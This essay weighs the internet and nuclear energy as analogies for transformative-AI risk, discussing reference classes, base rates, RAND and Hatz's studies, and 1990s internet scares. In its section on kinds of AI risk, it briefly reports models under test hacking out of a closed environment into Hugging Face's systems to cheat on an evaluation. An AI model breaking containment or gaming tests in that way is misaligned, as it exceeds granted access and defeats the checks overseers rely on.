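# The internet and nuclear energy as historical analogies for the risks of transformative AI

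## The two histories and the fears they are compared with

People who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often compare it to the internet and to nuclear energy, which here covers both reactors and bombs. Those who play the dangers down point to the internet as a technology that alarmed people and then became part of ordinary life, while those who take them seriously point to nuclear weapons as proof that an invention can put whole societies at risk. Both sides can draw on the history of nuclear power, the electricity that reactors make, because it includes real accidents and a public fear that many people think has done more harm than the accidents.

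Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the absence of nuclear war since 1945. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that eminent people once thought nuclear war unavoidable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, expected a strategic nuclear war and did not believe "that anything can be done to prevent it". The war never came, the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired, and Mueller counts the fear of AI among the false alarms. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* takes the earlier fears more seriously. Days after Hiroshima, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, wrote that the end of humanity was only a matter of time unless an international body took charge of the bomb. The article argues that it is hard to call her wrong, given the close calls since then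 and the disorder among today's governments.

### Four terms

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition of this kind in 2016. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, favour the term because a system could change society that much without matching human thought. One example would be software that did most of the world's research and office work at a small fraction of today's cost. The bar is very high. Their plots of world output and war-making capacity over some four thousand years both bend sharply at the Industrial Revolution, and no single later technology has had so broad an effect. By this measure neither the internet nor nuclear energy was transformative, so using them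 as analogies for transformative AI means reasoning from a smaller change to a larger one.

The term leaves open whether the change is good. In September 2026 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI "will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He meant this as a reason not to hold AI back. A day later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the industrial revolution to illustrate "upheaval and disarray", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

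A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, the standard example, led to the light bulb, the telephone and the factory motor. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list the internet as another. They note that economists do not generally count nuclear weapons or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies, although the bomb permanently changed warfare and diplomacy. Nuclear energy therefore had an extreme effect on a few areas of life, whereas the internet spread through nearly all of them.

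Civilisation-level disruption means harm or upheaval large enough to end or permanently damage organised society across much of the world. An all-out nuclear war would be an example, particularly if soot from burning cities dimmed the sun and ruined harvests for years. The 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl did serious harm to the region but was not a disruption on this scale.

Absorption is the process by which a society adapts to a technology until its harms are tolerated or controlled and ordinary life continues. The usual example is the car. In a 2023 essay excerpted by OODA Loop, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that the first car crash came soon after the first cars, and that people responded with speed limits, licences and drunk-driving laws rather than a ban. Even a thoroughly absorbed technology can do great harm, and road crashes still kill more than a million people a year.

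### What people fear from AI

"AI risk" covers at least five different fears, and a historical comparison can usually speak to only one or two of them.

An accident is harm that nobody intends, as when software that manages a power grid misreads its sensors and blacks out a city. Misuse is harm that somebody intends and that AI makes easier. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) summarises an August 2026 essay in which Gates warns that AI will let even unskilled criminals attack individuals, companies and governments, and make it easier to design a deadly new disease.

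A separate fear is loss of human control, in which a system pursues a goal by means that its makers did not authorise and cannot reliably stop. Pringle describes a small example that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models under test had hacked their way out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. No criminal had asked them to do this, and according to OpenAI they were pursuing a narrow testing goal. The episode is therefore weak evidence that machines have grand ambitions, though it is better evidence of how far a system may go to achieve a trivial goal.

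Another fear is war between states, either because AI gives one of them a decisive advantage or because the race to build it escalates out of control. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies Cold War game theory to the race between the United States and China. Both would be safer if both slowed down, but each must assume that the other will cheat, so neither does. Rivals who face this choice repeatedly can settle into a stable standoff, as the superpowers did with deterrence, but Kluth doubts that AI is stable enough for this. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where a miscalculation can start a fire that neither wants.

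Finally, AI could cause economic upheaval even if nobody misuses it and it works as intended. Gates expects many jobs to disappear permanently, with customer support, software engineering and paralegal work among the first. He also expects robots to change construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2023) thought the worry about jobs might be unique, but he expected the shift to be about as large as the earlier moves out of farming and manufacturing.

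Evidence against one of these fears is not evidence against another. If economists proved that AI would destroy no jobs on balance, the chance that a terrorist could use it to make a virus would not change. People also hold the fears separately. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is not worried about extinction but does worry about humans using AI to oppress and kill other humans.

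The histories are just as uneven. The internet provides decades of evidence about misuse and economic change. Reactors provide evidence about accidents, and warheads about war between states. None of them provides more than slight evidence about loss of control, because neither a network nor a warhead chooses its own means to an end. Although the evidence for each risk is largely separate, the causes are more connected, since a race between states leaves less time for testing, which leads to more accidents.

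### The internet from 1969, nuclear energy from 1938

The internet began as publicly funded research. In the 1960s, researchers in the United States and Britain independently developed the ideas behind it, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the ARPANET, which linked its first computers in 1969. In 1974, Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design of TCP/IP, the common rules by which separate networks exchange data. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, treats that paper as arguably the internet's real beginning. The ARPANET adopted the rules in 1983. Through the 1980s, the US National Science Foundation ran a backbone network, NSFNET, and encouraged its regional networks to take on commercial customers. Tim Berners-Lee opened the World Wide Web to the public in 1991, and in 1995 the government stopped funding NSFNET and left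 the infrastructure to private companies. By around the end of the 2010s, more than half of humanity was online, about fifty years after the first link.

Nuclear energy developed faster at the start. In Berlin in December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yielded a much lighter element, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August, less than seven years after the discovery. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Electricity took longer. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit a few bulbs in 1951, and a Soviet plant at Obninsk began to supply a grid in 1954. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to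 promote peaceful uses and guard against military ones, and in 1968 they opened the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature. The world's arsenals peaked in the mid-1980s at more than 60,000 warheads and have since shrunk to roughly a fifth of that. A little over 400 power reactors run today.

Nuclear reactors and bombs share their physics and some of their supply chain, but they are mostly different. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, against about 90 per cent for a weapon, so a power reactor can melt, burn or burst but cannot explode like a bomb. A reactor accident damages a region, whereas a government that launched its nuclear arsenal, deliberately or by mistake, could damage most of the world. The history of nuclear power raises the question of whether people were too frightened, and how much electricity they never generated as a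 result, while the history of nuclear weapons raises the question of whether people have been frightened enough. Anyone who says that "nuclear" turned out well or badly therefore has to specify power or weapons. The two histories are inseparable only when it comes to the spread of know-how. The American programme Atoms for Peace, which shared civilian technology from 1953, probably sped up the spread of weapons, though Vermeer adds that it also produced much of the system that now restrains them.

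### Three arguments from the past

The argument from false alarms is the most popular. People predicted disasters from many earlier technologies that never happened, so the predicted disaster from AI probably won't happen either. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, wrote in 2023 that every technology that matters, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", had set off a moral panic. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* counts nine such panics, from writing to social media. But the fears on that list mostly concerned memory, morals, privacy and family life rather than human extinction, which makes them less relevant to AI catastrophe. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a more relevant list, which includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, but concedes that the reasoning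 behind each prediction has to be judged separately from the pattern.

Nuclear weapons could cause civilisation-level disruption, and that one case is enough to disprove the claim that technology never poses such a danger. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) says that the bomb brought a "civilization-scale tail risk", a small chance of an enormous loss, even while everyday life went on under deterrence and treaties. But the example of the bomb doesn't by itself show that AI belongs in the same class. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws a lesson about method instead. In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air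 would lose it, and found that they could not. The article calls for the same rigour about AI, which is reasonable, but nobody has equations for a swarm of AI agents like the ones Bethe had for the reaction.

According to the argument from adaptation, the dangers were real, but societies learned to handle them over time. Gates used cars, personal computers and the internet as examples in 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that he added nuclear weapons, crediting the non-proliferation system with preventing the all-out war that his generation feared. This argument is hard to reconcile with the argument from false alarms, because if precautions prevented war, the people who demanded them were not hysterical. Mueller uses both arguments, since he also endorses the view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to".

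This argument depends on the condition "given time". The essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Under a test Makrehchi proposes, AI is following the usual course if labour markets, schools and law adjust within years, but a break with the past becomes more likely if AI overwhelms them within months. By August 2026, in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates was calling analogies to past innovations "misleading" because, he argued, no earlier technology could spread so quickly or think and move like a human. He still believes in adaptation but no longer assumes there will be time for it.

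### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Most of these comparisons are a single paragraph in an opinion piece. Researchers have made more careful ones, including a review of nuclear analogies by Hatz and a study by Vermeer, which the American policy research organisation RAND published in August 2024. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them largely because influential people already wanted to borrow from the way governments or scientists had governed them. Altman, for instance, had suggested an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA. Vermeer scores each technology on traits that matter for governance, such as whether it is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

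| Technology, as Vermeer scores it | Security or safety risks | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

On his account, AI resembles nuclear technology in that it is dual use, requires rare expertise and strikes some people as a threat to humanity. It differs in that commerce drives it more than the military does. The products also differ, since inspectors can track fissile material, test explosions and missiles, while a trained AI model is a file. Like the internet, AI has mostly civilian origins and intangible products, but the early internet posed no obvious threat to life or national security, whereas people have warned about AI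 since its inception.

The other two cases are a failed attempt to control a technology and a successful one. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, while American software firms seem to have lost sales. In the 1970s, geneticists paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. They were a small community that largely agreed on the risk. Vermeer finds no such agreement about AI, and observes that even many of those who signed a 2023 call for a pause ignored it.

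His recommendations depend on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and requires equipment that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If it poses little danger, light, privately led governance like the internet's may be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, shared norms like those geneticists built look more promising than export controls like those that failed for encryption.

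Vermeer's study is about what a government should do once it knows how dangerous AI is, whereas the three arguments from history are about whether AI is dangerous in the first place. Vermeer also puts reactors and weapons in one category, which suits a study of treaties and inspectors but would mislead a reader asking whether public fear was justified. His entry for the internet under security or safety risks is "No", which fits its early years best. He says that dangers such as attacks on critical infrastructure became apparent only much later. He connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms are hard to see while it is young and easy to change, and it has become hard to change by the time they are plain.

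## What a historical analogy can prove

Some people compare AI to the internet to predict that it will be safe, and others compare it to the atomic bomb to predict that it won't be. Philosophers have long studied when one case can support a prediction about another, and several of the most popular comparisons fail their tests.

### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy has this form: A had features F and outcome O, B also has features F, so B will probably have outcome O. Here A is the internet or nuclear energy, B is transformative AI, and O can be anything from a few years of minor disruption to the end of organised society.

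Some arguments of this form come close to proof and others are nearly worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) has examples of both. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a model made of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities are real, but Reid had no reason to think that having a moon affects whether a planet has life.

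Counting similarities does not help much, because there is no fixed list of properties to count and the person making the argument picks which ones to mention. This is a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will agree in another. AI and the internet both run on computers, have military and civilian uses and have made some companies very rich, but a critic could list just as many differences. Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that being the same colour, among swans, follows the same logical rules as being the same length, among lines. It would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

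In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. The shared features must be causally connected to the outcome in the old case, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once usefully reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. On Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

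In 2010, Paul Bartha turned this into something like a procedure. The first step is to identify which features mattered in the old case by explaining what connected F to O. The second is to check whether the new case lacks any of them. If it does, that difference is a critical disanalogy and the argument fails. Other differences, however striking, don't weaken the argument. A historical comparison therefore passes the test only if F helped to cause O and no disanalogy would stop it from doing so in the new case.

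Requiring a known cause is a little too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted laboratory sparks. He knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by metal points. But Franklin could propose an experiment, and nobody can run one on transformative AI before it exists, so a historical comparison needs a good causal explanation more than Franklin's analogy did. The test is also vaguer than it looks. According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, Bartha's criteria depend on ambiguous words like "relevant" and "critical", and two people who accept them could still disagree about whether a given difference matters. But their disagreement would be about causes,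 so evidence could help them resolve it.

Even an analogy that passes may establish less than its user wants. "Plausible" can mean that a claim has a certain probability, or only that it deserves investigation. In 1934 a pharmacologist called Schaumann noticed that a new compound, similar in structure to morphine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and trials on animals and then people showed that it did. Before those trials, the analogy was a good reason to test the drug but not to prescribe it.

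### "People feared the internet, and it turned out fine"

The most common argument is that people feared the internet and it turned out fine, so AI, which people now fear, will turn out fine too. Fear is the feature the two cases share, so the argument works only if fear helped make the internet turn out fine.

Fear of the internet may have helped it turn out well. People who worried about viruses and fraud wrote security software and passed laws. In that case, the analogy suggests that fear is useful, and it supports optimism about AI only if frightened people take comparable precautions again. If the fear made no difference, the fact that people also fear AI is no guide to how AI will turn out.

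A more careful version of the argument holds that people panic about every new technology, so their panic about AI is not evidence of danger. Suppose that is true, and that people are equally likely to fear a dangerous technology and a harmless one. Then learning that they fear AI should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the danger. Concluding that AI is safe would require separate evidence.

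The comparison is more useful when it focuses on features that could have made the internet tolerable rather than on fear. The internet spread over decades. Its failures mostly meant lost money, data or time, and engineers could usually repair a flaw after somebody had exploited it. Each of these features could plausibly cause a mild outcome, so it makes sense to ask whether AI shares them. If an AI system could spread within months or do irreversible harm, that difference would be critical even if AI resembled the internet in every other way.

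Nuclear weapons threaten civilisation because a chain reaction releases an enormous amount of energy in an instant, and because governments built tens of thousands of them and put many on missiles. Software does nothing similar, so the fact that AI is also powerful in some vague sense does not show that it threatens civilisation too. Anyone who puts AI in the same class has to describe and defend some other route from AI to mass death, such as an engineered disease. The argument then depends on that route, and the bomb is only an illustration.

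### Ten harmless technologies

The argument from false alarms can work without a known cause if it is based on a count of past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate its likely outcome, and the base rate is how often that outcome occurred within the class. Insurers price policies for young drivers this way, without knowing what will cause any particular crash.

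Suppose historians agreed on ten technologies that people had feared, none of which caused a civilisational catastrophe. The observed rate is zero in ten, but concluding that the eleventh carries no risk would be rash. The traditional correction is Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it occurs next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

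Laplace's rule assumes that every rate of catastrophe from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before any cases came in. Statisticians often prefer Harold Jeffreys's starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent. The formula then becomes (s + ½)/(n + 1), and the same ten cases give 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent.

We can also do without a starting assumption and ask how high the rate could be before ten harmless cases in a row became surprising. If each technology has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all ten are harmless is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p reaches 26 per cent, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound, so ten harmless technologies are compatible with a one in four chance that the next one ends civilisation.

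The two lower figures depend heavily on their starting assumptions. With no cases at all, both formulas give 50 per cent, which is an absurd estimate for the first technology anyone invented. Ten cases are also too few to shift a firm opinion much in either direction. Someone who started at 1 per cent, as firmly as if that estimate rested on a hundred cases, would move only to 0.9 per cent after seeing the ten.

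The record is similarly weak evidence for choosing between two estimates of the risk. Suppose one estimate is that each feared technology carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the other is 10 per cent. The chance of absorbing ten such technologies in a row without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent under the first estimate and about 35 per cent under the second, so the record favours the lower figure by only 2.6 to 1. Someone who had thought both equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 72 per cent, and would expect the next technology to carry a risk of 3.5 per cent instead of 5.5. Favouring the lower figure by 20 to 1 would take 32 technologies absorbed without a catastrophe, and bringing the upper bound below 1 per cent would take about 300.

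All of these calculations assume that the ten technologies were equally dangerous. Writing and the telephone had no obvious way to end civilisation, so surviving them is weak evidence that we would survive a technology that could. If only two of the ten could have done so, the relevant record is zero catastrophes in two. Laplace's rule then gives 25 per cent, and the upper bound rises to 78 per cent. The count may also understate past risk because of observation selection, since a severe enough catastrophe would have left nobody to count it. If a nuclear war destroyed most of the world next year, survivors who applied Laplace's rule to one catastrophe in ten would get 17 per cent, double the earlier figure, although nothing about AI would have changed.

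### Choosing the class

Before any of this arithmetic can start, somebody has to decide which past cases belong with AI, and that choice usually settles the answer.

If AI is a communication technology, it belongs with printing, the telegraph, radio and the internet. Printing helped spread decades of religious conflict, but none of these technologies ended organised society, so the natural forecast is a lot of disruption that people eventually get used to. The forecast is worse if AI is a weapon, like gunpowder, poison gas and the hydrogen bomb, because states have usually built the weapons they could build and have often used them, and at least one kind could destroy civilisation.

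Some people think of advanced AI as a new dominant species, for which the obvious precedent is *Homo sapiens*. Many of the larger animals fared badly after humans arrived, the Neanderthals are extinct, and chimpanzees survive in shrinking forests that people could clear if they wanted to. This reference class leads to the most alarming conclusion, but it has roughly one member, and using it means assuming that AI systems will compete with people the way animals compete with each other.

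Sceptics prefer the class of failed doomsday forecasts, which includes Mueller's and Palladium's examples. This class always suggests that a new forecast will fail, because it includes only forecasts that failed. Including all doomsday forecasts would make the comparison only slightly less circular, since nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of human extinction.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, suggests a more useful class: risks that at first seem as if they might threaten human survival. He thinks it is reasonable to start by giving such a risk something like a 10 per cent chance. If that estimate is well calibrated, fully understanding ten such risks should dispel the worry about nine of them. He also observes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Some of the concern about AI may therefore persist because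 nobody has managed to do the analysis. But that doesn't justify dismissing the risk, because only the completed analysis could provide reassurance.

AI has something in common with every one of these classes, so resemblance is not enough to choose between them. The fears about AI are separate, so it makes more sense to choose a class for each fear than one for AI as a whole. However, loss of control has no obvious class with enough members to be worth counting.

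### Reference class tennis

People who worry about AI have been arguing over what historical analogies can prove since at least 2005. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), which the economist Robin Hanson sent to a mailing list, describes a distinction drawn by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case, such as who is involved and what stands in their way. An outside view ignores most of those details and looks at how similar cases turned out. The outside view is often more accurate. In one experiment, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they correctly said one day before the deadline.

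Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), replying in the same thread, said there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Hanson offered one anyway, suggesting that they collect predictions of events that the forecaster had called unlike anything before and count how many happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of the result when he picked this class of predictions, and asked why he had not picked predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them, just as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

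Yudkowsky later called this game "reference class tennis". *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes three choices of reference class. A blogger had classed the expected transformation by AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had classed it with jumps in the speed of growth. Animal brains had doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson predicted from this series that the next economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, after which nothing went on as before. Whatever happens with AI, one of the three will be able to claim that he chose the right class.

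He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. He thought the outside view works when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and when similar forces are at work in all of them. Without the second condition, a class that included both the telephone and the hydrogen bomb would be so varied that almost anything could join. *The Outside View's Domain*, another of his essays, borrows an example from Plato of reasoning that ignores these forces. Socrates argues that sleeping and waking are opposites that produce each other, that life and death are opposites too, and that the living must therefore come from the dead.

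Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to end the conversation. He saw inside and outside views as a continuum. Outside views tend to use surface features that many people have already found useful, while inside views use concepts about how a thing works internally and longer chains of inference. He reasonably asked for the track record of people who had relied on concepts such as "self-improving". Yudkowsky is right that an outside view can hide a great deal of judgement in the choice of reference class, but someone who reasons from causes can go wrong at every step without any past case to reveal the mistake.

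In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he found people also using it for extrapolating a trend, for deferring to experts and for a feeling that an idea sounded too weird. He thought these habits were gaining credibility from experiments that had tested something else. He had also heard someone argue that everyone must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen advanced AI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since reference classes work best when there is plenty of experience to draw on. A critic replied that people who give up bad outside views may end up with worse inside views. That could well be true, but there are still no past cases of advanced AI taking off to use as a reference class.

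### Analogies that stand in for a model

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks the practice of using analogies to discuss AI risk does harm. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he argues that analogies give listeners the impression of a specific, credible model of how future AI will behave when no such model exists. One of his examples was an analogy discussed by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, about raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that might tear its keeper's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would do just as well, and said the main difference he could see was that the chimpanzee is frightening.

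He objects to using analogies as arguments, but not to using them to explain an idea or show how somebody pictures a problem. An analogy can also serve as one example in a reference class, but he considers this weak until somebody has searched for all the relevant examples, including counterexamples.

Barnett expected people to deliberately shape AI systems to fill roles in society. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but said it was a picture and not an argument. David Manheim replied that Barnett had nothing better to offer, because an extrapolation without an explicit model was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Chris Leong argued that most people need something concrete, and suggested that writers pair each analogy with a competing one and explain which fits better. Another commenter, RobertM, valued analogies because they compress a lot of information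 and so help people quickly find where they disagree.

Leong's suggestion seems to me the most practical, and it suits the internet and the bomb well. Someone told that AI is like the internet will probably imagine a service that people use, while someone told that it is like the bomb will probably imagine a device that a government keeps under guard. Neither speaker has argued for these details, and hearing both comparisons makes these details easier to notice. But Barnett is right that two analogies do not make a model. People who predict how AI will behave need evidence about AI, and they need to say what would change their minds, or they will face the charge that Barnett and two colleagues made in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

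### Hatz's review of 43 works

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology are mostly more careful than this. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) searched two large databases of scholarly work, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that drew on nuclear history to give advice about AI, then checked their reference lists for more. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI, which left 43 works.

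She sorts them by the problem they address. Some cover the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists first saw that a bomb was possible and tried to control it. Others deal with international security and draw on ideas about deterrence and arms races. A large group covers the international institutions AI needs. The IAEA is the favourite model, although most writers who discuss it stress its limits. The newest group deals with domestic safety rules and borrows practices from nuclear power, such as requiring developers to show that a risk is below a fixed threshold before they proceed.

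Critics of the nuclear analogy usually point to differences like the ones in Vermeer's study. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the analogy can still be useful, sometimes because of them. It provides concepts that can be adapted to AI. For example, one proposal turns mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. The analogy also helps people learn which nuclear policies would not work for AI. And because statesmen once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, people who propose something equally radical for AI can expect others to listen.

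Her sample makes this finding less surprising, because an author who thought nuclear history had no lessons for AI would be unlikely to write a paper that met her criteria. Still, her point is sound for her purpose, which is to design policy.

A historical analogy is much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Wolfgang Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and most of the benefits that Hatz lists are conceptual. The phrase "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" describes a possible standoff between states, but it doesn't show whether sabotage would work or whether the standoff would hold. Similarly, a precedent for radical proposals makes them easier to discuss but doesn't change how likely the danger is.

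The warnings are closer to predictions, so they need the similarity that the other uses can do without. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one work in the review, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Hesse's test applies here too, since the rejection isn't evidence that a similar plan for AI would fail unless a rival today would have the same suspicion and the same power to refuse. Several writers Hatz reviews acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

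Nuclear history can still help indirectly with an estimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers of probability think an analogy can show that a hypothesis is serious, meaning likely enough at the outset that evidence could make it convincing. The analogy with the bomb does this for the idea that a technology could cause civilisation-level disruption, but it doesn't establish whether the chance for AI is 1 per cent or 30. The analogy can also suggest what to measure. A model by Stafford and colleagues, included in Hatz's review, combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In the model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A forecaster who takes the model seriously would have to find out from the leading AI developers how far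 apart they are and whether safer systems lead them to deploy sooner.

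## The internet: what was feared and what happened

In the 1990s, people worried that the internet would bring pornography into children's bedrooms, help terrorists learn to build bombs, help criminals hide from the police and let an enemy cripple a country without firing a shot. Some of these fears rested on bad evidence, several came partly true, and the worst has not happened. The reasons for these outcomes vary, and a comparison with AI depends on them.

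### Pornography, bombs and secret codes

On 3 July 1995, Time magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn". It relied on a paper by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, who claimed that 83.5 per cent of images on Usenet, a collection of public discussion groups, were pornographic. According to 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, Rimm surveyed 917,410 images, stories and other items, mainly from adult bulletin boards. The law journal that published the paper did not use peer review, and an exclusivity deal kept other researchers from reading it in advance. Critics said he had studied the most pornographic parts of the network and drawn conclusions about all of it. According to the R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power*, Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared this to surveying the adult bookshops of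 Times Square to find out what Barnes & Noble sells.

By then the numbers had reached Congress. EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* quotes Senator Charles Grassley telling the Senate in June about 900,000 images and the 83.5 per cent as if they belonged together, although most of the items came from adult boards and the percentage was about Usenet. Grassley later dropped Rimm from a list of witnesses. In *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015), who wrote the Time story, called it the worst of his career and admitted that he had sensed the problem while writing it. In 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to expose children to "indecent" material online. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions a year later.

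Rimm's evidence was bad, but the worry about children was reasonable. In a 2023 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 73 per cent of American teenagers said they had watched pornography online, and on average, those who had were 12 when they first saw it. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check their visitors' ages. Ordinary life has continued despite online pornography, but legislators are still arguing about the problem that worried them in 1995.

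The fear about bombs followed the Oklahoma City attack of April 1995, which killed 168 people. Within hours, somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on such instructions. Her first draft would have covered any description of bomb-making on the internet, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The version that the Senate passed in June applied only to people who intended or knew that somebody would use the information for a crime. House and Senate negotiators removed the ban and asked the Justice Department for a study. The department reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find instructions, in reference books as well as online, and that criminals had probably used them.

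Negotiators removed the measure twice more. In March 1999 it returned in a bill for the relief of a single company, Kerr-McGee. The school massacre in Littleton, Colorado, followed in April, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net* connects the attack to bomb-making information online. A month later the Senate passed another bill with a similar amendment by Feinstein, but the Kerr-McGee bill made the ban law that summer.

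The instructions stayed online despite the law, and some bombers have used them. The brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013 followed a recipe from an online al-Qaeda magazine. But bombings did not surge as internet access spread. The United States Bomb Data Center counted 476 in 2006, which killed two people, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Bombings Your State Had Last Year* (2022) gives 381 for 2021. Both figures come from after the web began, so the internet may still have caused some of these attacks. Terrorist bombs are rarer. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* covers 110 related federal cases between 2009 and 2024, or about seven a year. A would-be bomber also needs materials, some skill and the desire to hurt people, and the internet supplied these less than it supplied recipes.

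Governments acted more on their fear of encryption than on any other fear about the internet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) worried that foreigners would use codes it could not read, and police worried that criminals would. Vermeer recounts that in the late 1970s the agency warned an engineers' association that a conference on cryptography would break the rules on arms exports. After a public dispute, the agency talked to academics, and in 1979 the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research. The agreement broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption and the government kept them out of its decisions.

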